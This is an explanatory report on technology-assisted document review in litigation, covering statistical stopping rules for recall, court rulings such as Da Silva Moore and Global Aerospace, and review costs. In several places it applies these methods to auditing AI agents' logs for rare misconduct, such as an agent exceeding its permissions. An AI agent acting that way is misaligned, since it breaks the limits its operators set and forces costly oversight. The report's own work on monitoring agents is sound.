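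Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, instead use a model to estimate the total number of responsive documents. Roughly, if 1,000 unread documents each have a 2% chance of being responsive, about 20 responsive ones remain. Of all the rules they tested, a version adjusted for uncertainty in the estimate came closest to the intended recall. But if the classifier fails to recognize some group of responsive documents, it gives them low probabilities, so the estimate will largely miss them too.

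All of these are rules of thumb. They may work on most collections, but somebody has to draw a random sample to give a court or an opponent a stated level of confidence about this one.

### Why repeated checks mislead

Suppose a lawyer codes a random sample before the review and finds 50 responsive documents in it. She doesn't tell the reviewers which documents they are. She counts how many of the 50 the reviewers have reached, stops the review when the count gets to 40, and reports 80% recall.

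The calculation looks harmless, but true recall is below 80% in about 58% of such reviews. She has checked the count over and over and stopped at the first moment it looked good enough, and such a moment is more likely to come when the sample happens to run ahead of the collection. Lewis and colleagues prove the point with a deliberately simple case. Every one of N documents is responsive, the goal is 50% recall, and the lawyer stops when the reviewers have reached half of a random sample of n. Average recall at that point is

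½ × n ÷ (n + 1) × (N + 1) ÷ N,

which is always below one half unless the sample is the whole collection. With a sample of ten from a large collection, it is about 45%. Larger samples shrink the average shortfall (with 50 documents and an 80% goal, it is under two points), but the lawyer still misses her goal more often than not.

Repeated samples of the discard pile have a similar fault. Under one common practice, a party draws a sample from the unread documents and stops if it contains nothing responsive. Otherwise, the party adds the sample to the training documents, continues the review and samples again later. If elusion stays near 0.5%, a sample of 300 has about a 22% chance of containing no responsive document, and the chance that at least one of five such samples contains none is about 72%. The party can truthfully report the last sample, but the figure is misleading if the party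 doesn't disclose the earlier samples.

Some reviewers use a countdown instead. They estimate the total number of responsive documents from a sample at the start, and stop when they have found the intended share of that number. If the estimate is too low, recall can appear to exceed 100%. If it is too high, they may review the whole collection without finding enough responsive documents to reach their target.

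### A rule with a guarantee

Lewis and colleagues solve the problem by choosing the stopping point before the review starts. Imagine all the responsive documents in the order in which a complete review would find them. The sampled ones are random draws from that line. If the review stops when it reaches the jth of r sampled documents, recall can be below a goal t only if at least j of the r happened to fall within the first t of the line. The chance of that is at most about

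C(r, j) tʲ(1 − t)ʳ⁻ʲ + C(r, j + 1) tʲ⁺¹(1 − t)ʳ⁻ʲ⁻¹ + … + tʳ,

where C(r, j) is the number of ways to choose j documents from r. The lawyer picks the smallest j that makes this sum 5% or less. With 50 sampled documents and a goal of 80%, stopping at the 40th gives 58%, as above. Stopping at the 45th gives 4.8%, so the lawyer can claim at least 80% recall with 95% confidence. The calculation doesn't depend on which software ranked the documents or how well it worked. Poor software only makes the review longer.

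The method also covers an older rule from Cormack and Grossman, which stops the review once it has found all of ten randomly chosen responsive documents. They claimed 70% recall with 95% confidence, but the rule guarantees slightly more than 74% at that confidence level, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. Lewis and colleagues consider it the only earlier rule of this kind that was statistically valid.

Such a small sample is usually a false economy, as their figures for a goal of 80% recall suggest:

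| Responsive documents in the sample | Stop when the review reaches | 95% upper bound on recall |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14th | 100% |
| 22 | 21st | 99.8% |
| 50 | 45th | 96.0% |
| 158 | 135th | 89.8% |
| 457 | 380th | 86.0% |

With a sample of 14 documents, the reviewers must find every one, and the last may be near the bottom of the ranking. Lewis and colleagues tried the rule on nine categories of Reuters news stories, with 100 random samples of each size. In one category, the worst review with a sample of 14 went through 759 of the collection's 805 batches. In another, the most expensive review with a sample of 14 cost 14 times as much as the most expensive with a sample of 30. A coding mistake can also prolong a review, because the software may rank the wrongly coded document last.

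Lewis and colleagues count recall above the goal as waste, and remark that a litigant who must hand over 80% of its responsive documents would not prefer to hand over 90%. An operator searching its own agents' logs for misconduct should usually want the extra 10%, if it has the resources to review the additional records.

Grossman and Cormack doubt that anyone should rely on recall estimates from a single case. They compare the practice to stopping an antibiotic as soon as the fever falls. Just as a doctor chooses a treatment that has worked in trials and completes the course, a lawyer should choose a method with a record of high recall. Grossman and Cormack also point out that a court can't tell from a recall figure whether further reading would find enough to justify its cost. But a good record doesn't guarantee the next result. In their own example, a method that found everything four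 times in five and nothing the fifth time would average 80% recall. The rule of Lewis and colleagues gives some protection against such a failure. It needs only a lower bound on recall, which is easier to get than the precise estimate that Grossman and Cormack rightly call infeasible.

Even a lower bound requires enough responsive documents in the sample. If 1% of the documents are responsive, reviewers have to code about 5,000 random documents to find 50, which is reasonable in a large case. But an auditor looking for something that agents do in one log out of 10,000 would have to read about 500,000 logs to find 50 examples before the search could begin.

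## Da Silva Moore (2012) and what courts have accepted since

By 2011, lawyers had some evidence that review software could compete with human readers, but many would not use it until a judge had approved it. That October, Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York who managed civil cases before trial, told them in a trade magazine to treat his article as a sign of judicial approval until a court issued a decision. On 24 February 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, Peck issued what appeared to be the first court opinion to approve "computer-assisted review", his name for TAR.

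Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its American public relations subsidiary, MSL, over what they called a "glass ceiling" of lower pay, fewer promotions and discriminatory dismissals. MSL had more than three million emails to search. The parties had agreed that MSL could use predictive coding, and Peck used a footnote to correct blogs that reported he had ordered it. The plaintiffs disputed how MSL would apply the method. Their consultant told Peck in January 2012 that they did not object to the method itself or to the confidence levels MSL proposed. When the two sides filed a joint protocol in February, the plaintiffs added a paragraph objecting to it "in its entirety", because Peck had largely rejected the version they wanted.

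### The protocol

The search covered the archived email of about thirty employees, including MSL's president and most of its human resources staff. It was a two-phase review of the kind described in the previous section:

1. MSL's lawyers coded a random sample of 2,399 emails from the whole collection, enough for a margin of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. The sample gave them a baseline for estimating recall and precision, and it also became part of the seed set.
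2. Senior lawyers added to the seed set. They ran keyword searches such as "promotion and Da Silva Moore" and coded the top fifty hits from each. They also added documents they had picked out by judgment, and coded another 4,000 that matched keywords the plaintiffs had suggested.
3. The software scored every email from 0 to 100. The lawyers coded at least 500 of its suggestions, and the software learned from their decisions. They were to do this seven times, but could stop earlier if a round changed the number of predicted relevant documents by less than 5% and turned up no new "hot" (highly relevant) ones.
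4. The lawyers then coded a second random sample of 2,399, this time from the discard pile, to estimate what the search had missed.
5. The plaintiffs had five days to object to the results. MSL did not have to begin its final review until the parties or the court had settled any objection.
6. MSL's lawyers read everything the software predicted to be relevant and produced what they agreed was relevant and not privileged.

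At every stage before the last, MSL showed the plaintiffs each document its lawyers had coded, relevant or not, except the privileged ones. The plaintiffs could challenge the coding, first with MSL and then before the judge. They had to return the irrelevant documents afterwards.

A margin of error of two percentage points on three million emails is 60,000 emails. The margin is narrower for rare documents, but even if a second sample had contained no responsive emails, the review could still have missed about 3,700.

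Both samples covered only the emails MSL had agreed to search. Peck left out seven male employees whose treatment the plaintiffs wanted to compare with their own, because he thought the plaintiffs could question those men directly. He also left out the chief executive, who worked in France, and managers of offices where none of the five women had worked. The parties agreed not to search mobile phones or most instant messages. Some of these choices could be revised in a second phase.

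### The cutoff and the plaintiffs' objections

MSL wanted to read and produce only the 40,000 highest-ranked emails, which would cost $200,000 at $5 each. Peck called the proposal a "pig in a poke", because nobody could know where the relevant emails would run out until MSL had trained the software. He said the cutoff would not work if it left behind a tremendous number of highly responsive documents. He later wrote more generally that courts are unlikely to approve a stopping point before a party has trained its software and checked the results. The protocol instead let MSL ask the court to limit its review if the final round returned more than 40,000 documents.

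He also treated the seven training rounds as provisional. If the software was still doing "weird things" after the seventh, he was prepared to order another round or two, "or five or 500".

The plaintiffs took their objections to Andrew Carter, the district judge in charge of the case, but Peck replied to them in his opinion. They argued first that Peck had given MSL's lawyers unlawful "cover", since Rule 26(g) required those lawyers to certify the production as complete and correct. Peck replied that the rule requires this certification only for a party's initial disclosures. He added that with more than three million emails, no lawyer could honestly certify a production as complete, whatever the search method.

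They also argued that MSL's method had to pass the test for expert evidence under Rule 702 and the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision, which requires judges to keep unreliable expert testimony from juries. In a filing posted on a law firm's website as *Plaintiff Objections* (2013), they argued that a formal presentation of the evidence would have exposed its unreliability, and pointed to TREC as the source of proper standards. Peck held that the test applies to evidence at trial, not to how a party searches for documents. A judge admits or excludes an email based on what it is (for example, hearsay or a business record), regardless of how it was found. Peck quoted his 2011 article, in which he had written that he might care less about the science inside the vendor's "black box" than about whether it found responsive documents with reasonably high recall and precision. He would also want proof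 of a valid process, including quality control.

This is a good reason to be lenient about search methods in discovery, but it does not apply well to an audit of agent logs. An audit's main result is often a statement about the whole collection, such as that no agent exceeded its permissions, and that statement is only as reliable as the search behind it. Peck said that the expert-evidence test would apply if MSL wanted to put the results of its protocol before a jury.

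The third and strongest objection was that the protocol had no agreed standard of relevance and did not state how many relevant documents the second sample could contain before the search counted as a failure. On relevance, Peck answered that the plaintiffs' own requests defined it, that the plaintiffs would see MSL's coding, and that perhaps only 5% of disagreement among reviewers comes from close questions. He probably relied too much on the 5% figure, given what the senior lawyers in the 2008 TREC appeals had written about shifting definitions of responsiveness. But seeing the coding did give the plaintiffs a practical way to catch a narrow reading of their requests.

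The plaintiffs accused Peck of "kicking the can down the road" by not setting a pass mark. He agreed that he was postponing the question and thought he should. He wrote that one hot document in the sample might mean retraining the software or trying another method, while several that added nothing to the case might not matter. He also wanted to know how many documents MSL would produce, at what cost, and whether the suit would become a class action. His reasoning is sensible as far as it goes, because a count of missed documents ignores what they contain. But the parties would argue about how many misses were acceptable only after MSL had paid for the review, when it would have a strong incentive to call the result good enough.

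Peck gave five reasons for his approval: the parties' agreement, the volume of email, the software's superiority to keyword searches or manual review, the need to keep costs proportionate, and the openness of MSL's process. As evidence of the software's superiority, he relied on the Verizon study and Grossman and Cormack's 2011 comparison, and he called it a "myth" that manual review is the gold standard. The evidence was weaker than he suggested, as the previous section explained, though he noted Grossman and Cormack's warning that technology-assisted reviews are not all equal. The parties' agreement and MSL's openness depended on cooperation that another producing party might not offer.

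Carter upheld the rulings in April 2012. Law Journal Newsletters' *Judge Peck's Predictive Coding Decision in Da Silva Moore OK'd* (2012) reports that the plaintiffs had by then asked for Peck's removal from the case. *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*, a summary by the law firm K&L Gates, gives Carter's reasons. He found Peck's rulings well reasoned, noted that the protocol let the plaintiffs take part and contained ways to measure reliability, and called it speculative to label the method unreliable before MSL had used it. He would not stop the plaintiffs from getting relevant information if the method failed or the sample was too small. But he was asking only whether Peck had made a clear error, so a memorandum written that week, *Judge Carter Adopts Magistrate Judge Peck's Order* (2012), described his ruling as procedural and cautious. Both judges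 approved the plan before it had produced any results.

### From agreement to acceptance

Peck called his decision relatively easy because the parties had agreed to the software. He thought it would be slightly harder if the requesting party objected to TAR altogether, and harder still if that party wanted to force TAR on a producing party that preferred another method.

The Sedona Conference recounts that in *Dynamo Holdings v. Commissioner* (2014), the requesting party objected outright to TAR as an "unproved technology", and the US Tax Court disagreed. The court compared the choice to deciding whether a paralegal or a senior attorney should read a box of paper, which courts normally leave to the party. The other side could complain afterwards if the production was incomplete.

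In March 2015, Peck declared in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.* that it was "black letter law", or settled law, that courts will permit a producing party to use TAR if it wants to. He warned against holding TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review, since parties might then spend more arguing about the software than they saved by using it. He told counsel that their protocol was somewhat vague and generic, and repeated that his approval did not make it suitable for other cases.

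"Black letter law" was a bold description of a line of cases only three years old, and Peck had written the first and most cited of them himself. According to The Sedona Conference, the judges in several of the earliest cases gave considerable weight to the parties' cooperation, so those cases are weaker authority for using TAR against an opponent's wishes. After he retired, Peck served as a liaison to the team that drafted The Sedona Conference's survey. Later courts nevertheless adopted his description. A federal court in Utah quoted it in *Entrata v. Yardi Systems* (2018) when it held that a party that had not agreed to a different method needed no permission to use TAR.

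In *Hyles v. City of New York*, Peck (2016) ruled that he could not force the City to use TAR. Pauline Hyles was suing the City for discrimination and wanted it to search its files with TAR, but the City preferred keywords. The law firm Farrell Fritz quotes Peck as calling TAR the best and most efficient search tool for most cases and saying that he would have liked the City to use it. But he held that a producing party is best placed to choose its own method, and that the City did not have to use the best tool as long as the results were reasonable and proportional. He wrote that a time might come when refusing TAR would be unreasonable, but "[w]e are not there yet".

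Hyles therefore had to accept a search that the judge thought would probably be less complete. Other courts have followed the ruling, sometimes with a warning. In *In re Mercedes-Benz Emissions Litigation* (2020), a special master (someone the court appoints to handle part of a case) let the defendants keep their search terms but said he would not look favourably on later complaints about the cost. The Sedona Conference found three decisions that did order TAR, all after the producing party had contributed to delays or other problems with discovery. In one of them, *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), the City had been reading its documents one by one, and the plaintiffs had complained repeatedly about the pace.

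Courts in Ireland and England reached the same position at about the same time. The Irish High Court allowed TAR over the requesting party's objection in *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation v. Quinn* (2015), and the Court of Appeal upheld the ruling. The first English approval, *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property* (2016), came at the parties' joint request, as in New York. Later that year, the English High Court approved TAR over the other party's objection in *David Brown v. BCA Trading*.

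### Keyword culls and broken agreements

Once courts had accepted TAR, parties argued over what they could do before running it. In *In re Biomet* (2013), a product-liability case about hip implants, the company first used keywords to cut its collection from 19.5 million documents and attachments to 3.9 million. It then removed duplicates, ran TAR on the rest and identified almost two million documents for production. The plaintiffs argued that the keyword search had tainted the rest of the process, and asked the court to make Biomet start again with TAR on the whole collection.

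The judge accepted that TAR might well have found more. But testing the plaintiffs' theory would have cost Biomet a million dollars or more, and he could not find that the likely benefit justified the expense, even with hundreds of plaintiffs and a very large amount at stake. As The Sedona Conference quotes him, he was deciding only whether Biomet's procedure met its obligations, not whether TAR alone was better.

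The keywords had removed four-fifths of the collection before the software was run. If 1% of those 15.6 million documents were responsive, Biomet missed 156,000 responsive documents, and sampling the documents the software rejected would not reveal them. Judges remain divided over whether parties may apply search terms before TAR. A Michigan court held in *FCA v. Cummins* (2017) that a party should run TAR before applying search terms. In 2022, a New Jersey court refused to let defendants in litigation over breast implants apply search terms first, partly because they had not shown that searching everything would be too burdensome. Several other courts have allowed it, and Peck did so in *Rio Tinto* because the parties had agreed to it, though he thought it should not happen in a perfect world.

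Agreement between the parties also explains the best-known refusal of TAR. In *Progressive Casualty Insurance v. Delaney* (2014), the parties had negotiated a protocol under which Progressive would apply search terms and have people review the hits. The court had made that protocol an order. Progressive found the review too expensive and switched to TAR without asking the other side or the court. It then sought permission to keep using TAR, but only on the documents that matched the search terms. The judge refused and told Progressive to produce every matching document except privileged ones.

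Her opinion cites studies that found TAR more accurate than keywords or human review, but she objected that Progressive had broken a court order, had not been open about the change, and had proposed a plan that departed from its own vendor's guide to best practice. Four days later, in *Bridgestone Americas v. IBM*, a federal court in Tennessee let the plaintiff make a similar change with more than two million documents left to review, and expected full openness in return. The two rulings suggest that a party can change its method partway through if it asks first.

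### What a party must disclose

MSL's openness made Peck's approval easier, and he recommended such openness to other litigants but did not require it. The Sedona Conference describes MSL's disclosure as voluntary, which is true of the final offer. But in December 2011 Peck had told MSL that if it used predictive coding, it would have to hand over its seed set, including the documents it had marked non-responsive. Otherwise, he said, the plaintiffs could not tell whether MSL was training the software properly.

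Other judges doubted that they could order a party to disclose its seed set. The *Biomet* plaintiffs asked for the whole seed set, and the judge said he was "puzzled" about what authority they had for the request. Rule 26 gives a party access to relevant documents, and much of a seed set is irrelevant by design. He still urged Biomet to reconsider. *Rio Tinto* did not settle the matter because the parties had agreed to disclose their non-privileged training documents, as K&L Gates explains in *Magistrate Judge Peck Addresses TAR, Provides Insight on Important Issues*. But Peck observed that the seed set matters much less in continuous active learning. A requesting party could instead look at estimated recall, gaps in the production and samples of the discarded documents.

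In the cases through 2022 that The Sedona Conference surveyed, American courts generally encouraged disclosure without requiring it. In *Entrata*, the court held that Rule 26(g) does not oblige lawyers to reveal how they collected and reviewed their documents. In *Kaye v. New York City Health and Hospitals* (2020), the court held that a requesting party has no right to examine the other side's method unless it first identifies a deficiency in what it received. English practice seems somewhat stricter about notice. The High Court remarked in 2020 that a party intending to use TAR should notify the other side.

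Under the American approach, the requesting party needs evidence that documents are missing before it can look at the discard pile, where the missing documents would be. Sometimes it can find that evidence elsewhere. In *Winfield*, the plaintiffs had examples of documents that the City's reviewers seemed to have marked wrongly. The judge examined 20 documents that the City submitted and found that reviewers had initially miscoded five. She concluded that the software was sound because the City had trained it on more than 7,000 documents, but she still ordered the City to give the plaintiffs random samples of its non-responsive documents. The City's description of its process and its training of reviewers stayed confidential as lawyers' work product.

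Courts demand more from a party that has broken a promise. In *In re Valsartan* (2020), a drug-liability case, the defendant used TAR without giving the timely notice that a court order required. The court allowed the plaintiffs to inspect 5,000 documents the software had marked non-responsive, a condition the defendant had rejected during negotiations.

Federal antitrust agencies check how companies use TAR in merger reviews even when nothing suggests a problem. The Federal Trade Commission's 2021 model request requires a company to describe its intended use of TAR in writing before starting. Subject-matter experts must review the training documents, and the company must report recall, precision and confidence levels. It must also let the agency review statistically significant samples of the documents the software discarded. The Justice Department's antitrust division makes similar demands.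 For an outside auditor of agent logs, this is probably a better model than discovery between private parties, because the auditor gets a sample of the discarded material without first proving that the search failed.

### How much a search must find

These courts accepted a reasonable process that the party could document and defend, usually with a random sample to check the results. They did not always require the sample. In *Independent Living Center v. City of Los Angeles* (2014), the court ordered the city to use TAR but required a quality check only if the plaintiff wanted one and paid half the cost. Later judges have been more demanding, and a 2018 order in litigation over the price of broiler chickens prescribed a detailed validation procedure.

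None of the rulings on recall that The Sedona Conference describes sets a minimum that binds other courts. They come from trial judges and special masters, whose decisions other judges are free to ignore, and who decided whether a figure was reasonable in a particular case. In *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems* (2020), the first TAR review reached an estimated recall of 68.5%. The plaintiff insisted on 75% to 85%, and the company agreed to 80% and had reached 85% when it stopped. The plaintiff then asked for further review of 1,850 leftover documents. The judge refused, saying that 85% was within the typical range and that the plaintiff was in effect demanding 100%.

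A recall figure within the usual range may still not be enough. In *In re Diisocyanates*, an antitrust case about industrial chemicals, the parties told the special master that recall of 70% to 80% was generally acceptable. The defendants' searches achieved between 74% and 89%, counting documents lost to keyword searches as well as to TAR. In October 2022 the special master found those figures reasonable but ordered two of the defendants to continue their review. In the last batches their reviewers had coded, 15% and 19% of the documents were still relevant, and he thought that in a case built on circumstantial evidence, even fairly repetitive documents could help show what had happened. The two defendants had to continue at least until the rate fell to 10% and the new documents they found were no longer worth the effort.

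He also examined the contents of the missed documents, much as Peck had proposed to do ten years earlier, and most resembled ones the defendants had already found. He did this because he thought recall alone was of limited use in judging whether a party had searched properly for rare documents. Recall alone would also be of limited use to an auditor looking for a single damaging run.

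## Global Aerospace v. Landow and the cost of review

Two months after *Da Silva Moore*, a Virginia state judge in *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation* let a group of defendants use predictive coding over the other side's objection. Three hangars at the Dulles Jet Center had collapsed in a snowstorm in February 2010, wrecking many of the aircraft inside. Owners and insurers sued the small Landow companies that had built and owned the hangars. Only seven Landow employees had worked on the project, but copies of the companies' computers came to eight terabytes. After a contractor removed duplicates and system files, Landow still had about 250 gigabytes to search. Its lawyers estimated the cost of searching that collection by different methods, and later reported what their chosen method had found.

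### The defendants' estimates

Landow Aviation's *Memorandum in Support of Motion for Protective Order*, filed on 9 April 2012, put the collection at more than two million documents and compared three ways to find the relevant ones.

| Method | Relevant documents found | Cost of the first pass |
|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 60% | $2 million and 20,000 hours |
| Keyword search | 20% | Less than reading everything; no figure given |
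| Predictive coding | 75% or more | About 1/100 of reading everything |

These are an advocate's estimates, and none of the recall figures came from Landow's own documents. The first and third are rounded averages from Grossman and Cormack's 2011 comparison, and the 20% is from the STAIRS test. Landow tried some of the plaintiffs' keywords on the files of three employees, and 85% of the documents containing "inspection" were irrelevant. That is a good reason to expect low precision from keywords, but it doesn't show how many relevant documents they would miss.

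The estimate for human reading may have been too low. It assumed that reviewers would read two million documents in 20,000 hours, or 100 an hour, at a dollar per document. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, reported in *Where the Money Goes* (2012) that 100 an hour was about the highest rate anyone claimed, even for motivated, experienced reviewers with simple documents. That rate leaves 36 seconds per document, in which a trained speed reader can skim about 600 words at half comprehension. At 50 documents an hour, Landow's review would have taken 40,000 hours.

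The figure of 1/100 was based on the assumption that a lawyer could train the software by coding 3,000 documents or fewer, and it covered only the first sorting. Lawyers or paralegals would still have to read whatever the software selected before Landow produced it.

### What the order settled

The plaintiffs replied that Landow should produce all its responsive documents, not 75% of them. Jones Day, the law firm that argued against the motion, gives another reason for the plaintiffs' refusal in *Predictive Coding* (2012). Landow's lawyers would not say how many emails they had, how many dated from the key period or how they had organized the files, so the plaintiffs could not judge whether the method suited the collection.

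Judge James Chamblin declined to hear expert testimony. He compared predictive coding to a roomful of lawyers looking at documents, and asked why it wasn't simply the method Landow wanted to use. *Technology-Assisted Review* (Burns and Morton, 2014) reprints his two-sentence order of 23 April 2012. The order gave Landow 60 days to process the documents and up to 60 more to produce them, and let the plaintiffs object to the results. Jones Day argues that Landow could have done the same without asking permission. To get the order, Landow had filed a 19-page brief, flown in three experts and a senior partner, and accepted a timetable that it failed to meet. On the 60th day, its lawyers wrote that processing was unfinished.

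The order does not mention recall. Landow had proposed a minimum of 75% in its brief, but at the hearing its lawyer told the judge that the court did not have to approve any parameters.

### What the review found

The collection contained 1.3 million documents. According to ABA Journal's *Is predictive coding better than lawyers at document review?*, Landow's lawyers coded 5,000 of them, and the software then marked about 173,000 as relevant. The lawyers checked a sample of about 400 of these and found that 80% were relevant. In a sample of the documents the software rejected, 2.9% were possibly relevant.

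Landow found about 138,000 relevant documents (80% of 173,000) and missed about 33,000 (2.9% of 1,127,000), so recall was about 81% by the formula in the first section.

The uncertainty in that figure depends on the size of the discard sample, which the ABA Journal does not give. If it was also 400, the 95% interval for elusion runs from about 1.3% to 4.5%, and recall could be anywhere from 73% to 91%. In that case, Landow could not have claimed with 95% confidence that recall had reached 75%. A discard sample of about 760 would have been enough to support that claim, ignoring the uncertainty in precision. Landow's own lawyers coded both samples, although the brief had promised to let the plaintiffs inspect them, except for privileged documents and sensitive irrelevant ones.

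eDiscovery Daily Blog's *Is 31,000 Missed Relevant Documents an Acceptable Outcome?* answered that human reviewers might have missed more than 62,000. That comparison relies on the brief's forecast of 60% for human review, which nobody checked by reading Landow's collection in full.

The trade-press article *Ediscovery* reports that the court accepted the production after a hearing on 7 December 2012, at which the plaintiffs raised no objection. Its sources were Landow's lawyer, his consultant and the software company OrcaTec. OrcaTec's chief scientist, Herbert Roitblat, co-wrote the Verizon study and was one of Landow's experts. Landow's lawyer now put the cost of a full manual cull at $1.5 million, and the article credits the software with saving "hundreds of thousands of dollars" in legal fees. Taken literally, that is less than $1 million, so at least a third of the cost remained. The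 saving is large, but far below the 99% in the brief.

Most of the remaining work was probably human reading. Five lawyers reviewed the documents the software had selected. At the brief's rate of 100 documents an hour, reviewing 173,000 documents would take 1,730 hours, or nearly nine weeks for five people. Coding the 5,000 training documents would take 50 hours.

### Where large companies spent their money

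RAND's study covered document productions more typical of large companies. Eight very large companies, three of them in drugs, biotechnology or medical devices, supplied cost data on 57 lawsuits and regulatory investigations. RAND warned against generalizing from the data because the companies had volunteered and chosen the cases themselves. None of the eight was using predictive coding for review.

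Review typically accounted for 73% of spending, processing for 19% and collection for 8%. Outside law firms received about 70% of the total. RAND thought that contract lawyers' pay could not fall much further and that people could not read much faster, so large savings would have to come from reading fewer documents. It set a target, which it called arbitrary, of cutting review costs by three-quarters, to about the cost of processing. Its main evidence that software could meet this target was a study in which the vendor Equivio claimed to save about 80% of lawyers' hours but left out its own fees.

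eDiscovery Daily Blog's *eDiscovery Trends*, from a vendor's website, gives RAND's cost per gigabyte as about $14,000 for review and $20,000 in total. Everlaw's *Ediscovery Costs in 2026*, from another vendor, puts the total at $18,000. The blog adds that predictive coding could bring review below $2,000 per gigabyte. A cut of three-quarters would leave $3,500, so that figure requires a reduction of about 86%.

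Cost per gigabyte is a poor predictor of what review will cost in any one case. Landow's brief assumed 250 gigabytes, which would cost $3.5 million to review at $14,000 each. But the *Ediscovery* article says OrcaTec received only 27 gigabytes, containing the 1.3 million documents, which would cost $378,000 at the same rate. *Discovery Cost Projections*, a draft guide from George Washington University's law school, says studies have found tenfold to hundredfold differences in cost per gigabyte or per document. The shares of spending that go to review, processing and collection vary less. The guide puts them at 68%, 19% and 13%, close to RAND's figures.

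### Prices per document

In these early cases, the price of human review ranged from Landow's $1 for a first pass by contract reviewers to the $5 that MSL expected to pay in *Da Silva Moore*. The $5 also covered a check for privilege by MSL's lawyers.

In *Gabriel Technologies v. Qualcomm* (2013), Qualcomm's side had paid $2.83 million for H5, one of the two successful teams in the TREC comparison, to sort almost 12 million records with software. The judge found the sum, about 24 cents a record, reasonable. Lawyers then read the records that H5 had marked as responsive, at additional cost.

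Current prices for generative AI review come mainly from vendors. Cloudficient's *Your review cost problem starts at collection* uses 30 cents per document for AI-assisted review, and applies that figure only to documents left after earlier culling. Cloudficient argues that customers should collect less, so it has a reason to make the later stages look expensive. If the figure is typical, AI review costs about as much per document as H5 charged over a decade ago, and much less than human review.

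Many customers aren't charged per document. Everlaw says that most software now has an all-in price per case or per month. Decover's *Buyer's Guide*, which promotes the company's own AI product, lists 2026 hosting rates of $5 per gigabyte a month on self-service platforms and $25 to $40 with full service. At those rates, hosting Landow's 250 gigabytes would cost between $1,250 and $10,000 a month.

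### Three kinds of cost

A price per document is hard to interpret without knowing which documents it applies to. The total cost of a review is roughly

F + cN + h × (recall × responsive documents ÷ precision).

F is the fixed cost of preparing and checking the search. N is the number of documents in the collection, c is the cost of running the software on one document, and h is the cost of having a person read one. The part in brackets is the number of documents the software marks. For Landow, that number is 0.81 × 171,000 ÷ 0.80, or about 173,000.

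The costs of processing, hosting and running a model over every document grow with the collection, and they can be very high even if most documents prove irrelevant. Logikcull, another vendor, describes 20 months of discovery in which Samsung paid its vendors $13.1 million to handle more than 11 million documents. That total excluded review, and most of it went on processing, production and hosting. Samsung produced only about 8% of the documents.

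People must read more documents when there are more responsive documents or more false alarms. If the precision of Landow's software had been 40% at the same recall, its lawyers would have had to read twice as many documents.

The fixed costs include training the software or writing prompts, and coding a validation sample. These costs don't grow with the size of the collection, but each new question adds to them. Jones Day notes that training increases with the number of concepts the software must find, and that predictive coding therefore works best when there are many documents for each request. In *EORHB v. HOA Holdings*, a Delaware judge ordered both sides to use predictive coding, though neither had asked for it. He later let the plaintiffs return to ordinary review because they expected to have so few relevant documents that the software would probably cost more than it was worth.

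The table applies these prices to Landow's 1.3 million documents, on the assumption that generative AI would have marked the same 173,000 documents as the trained software did. It leaves out the vendor's fee for the trained software and the cost of validation.

| Method | Human reading at $1 per document | Human reading at $5 per document |
|---|---|---|
| People read everything | $1.3 million | $6.5 million |
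| People code 5,000 documents and read the 173,000 marked | $178,000 | $890,000 |
| AI reads everything at 30 cents, and people read the 173,000 marked | $563,000 | $1.26 million |

Trained software and generative AI both cost far less than having people read everything. Generative AI costs more than trained software because the user pays for the AI to read every document, unless the vendor's fee for the trained software is also high.

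The proportions would be very different in a search of agent logs for rare misconduct. If one log in 10,000 shows the behaviour, a set of 1.3 million contains only 130 examples, which would cost $650 to read at $5 each. A model that wrongly flags 1% of the other logs would add about 13,000 to read, at a cost of $65,000. Running the model over all the logs would cost $390,000 at 30 cents each, and probably more, since the log of a long run contains much more text than an email. Validation could cost more than everything else. About 13% of Landow's documents were relevant, so its lawyers could expect to find 50 relevant ones in a random sample of about 380. An auditor would need to read about 500,000 random logs to expect 50 examples, which would cost $2.5 million.

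### Who pays

A producing party ordinarily pays for its own search. Landow had asked that, if the judge rejected predictive coding, the plaintiffs pay the extra cost of whatever method he required instead. The judge approved the software, so he did not have to rule on that request.

In *Gabriel*, the plaintiffs lost and had to pay the $2.83 million cost of the search as part of an award of legal fees, which US patent law allows in exceptional cases. In *Chevron v. Donziger* (2013), Patton Boggs, a law firm outside the lawsuit, asked for someone else to pay for its response to a subpoena. The judge had urged both sides to consider how far predictive coding could reduce the burden, but the firm ignored the subject apart from one footnote. He inferred that an answer would not have helped the firm's case and refused its request. A party that complains about the cost of a search may therefore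 have to explain why cheaper software would not solve the problem.

Using TAR does not guarantee a cheap search. In *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems* (2020), the court made the plaintiff, who had requested the documents, pay for the company's TAR, which Spirit would ordinarily have paid for itself. Spirit had extended its review to 85% recall after the plaintiff demanded more, and the later stages of such a review tend to cost more for each relevant document found. Reaching 85% by another method might have cost even more.

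## The Broiler Chicken order and how a finished review is checked

In *Da Silva Moore*, Peck approved a search without deciding how many missed documents would make it a failure. Six years later, a federal court in Illinois adopted a much fuller procedure for checking a finished review. The plaintiffs in the Illinois case alleged an agreement to restrict the supply of broilers, chickens raised for meat, and the court later let part of the claim go forward in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2023). According to Bauer's commentary, written soon after the order, Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert expected heavy document discovery and brought in Maura Grossman, the co-developer of CAL, as special master to settle disputes about it. Her procedure is part of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information*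 (2018).

### Separate samples and a blind expert

The check began once a producing party reasonably believed it had found substantially all the responsive, non-privileged documents. The party then grouped the documents in its collection by how each had been handled and drew a random sample from each group.

| Pile | Sample if the party used TAR | Sample if people read everything |
|---|---|---|
| Coded responsive | 500 | 500 |
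| Read by a person and coded not responsive | 500 | 2,500 |
| Never read, because the software set them aside | 2,000 | None |

The party then mixed the 3,000 documents together and removed every sign of which pile they came from and how anyone had coded them. A lawyer who knew the case and the requests (the order's "subject matter expert") coded them all again. At 50 documents an hour, this takes about 60 hours, however large the collection. A party that considered the samples disproportionate could ask for smaller ones.

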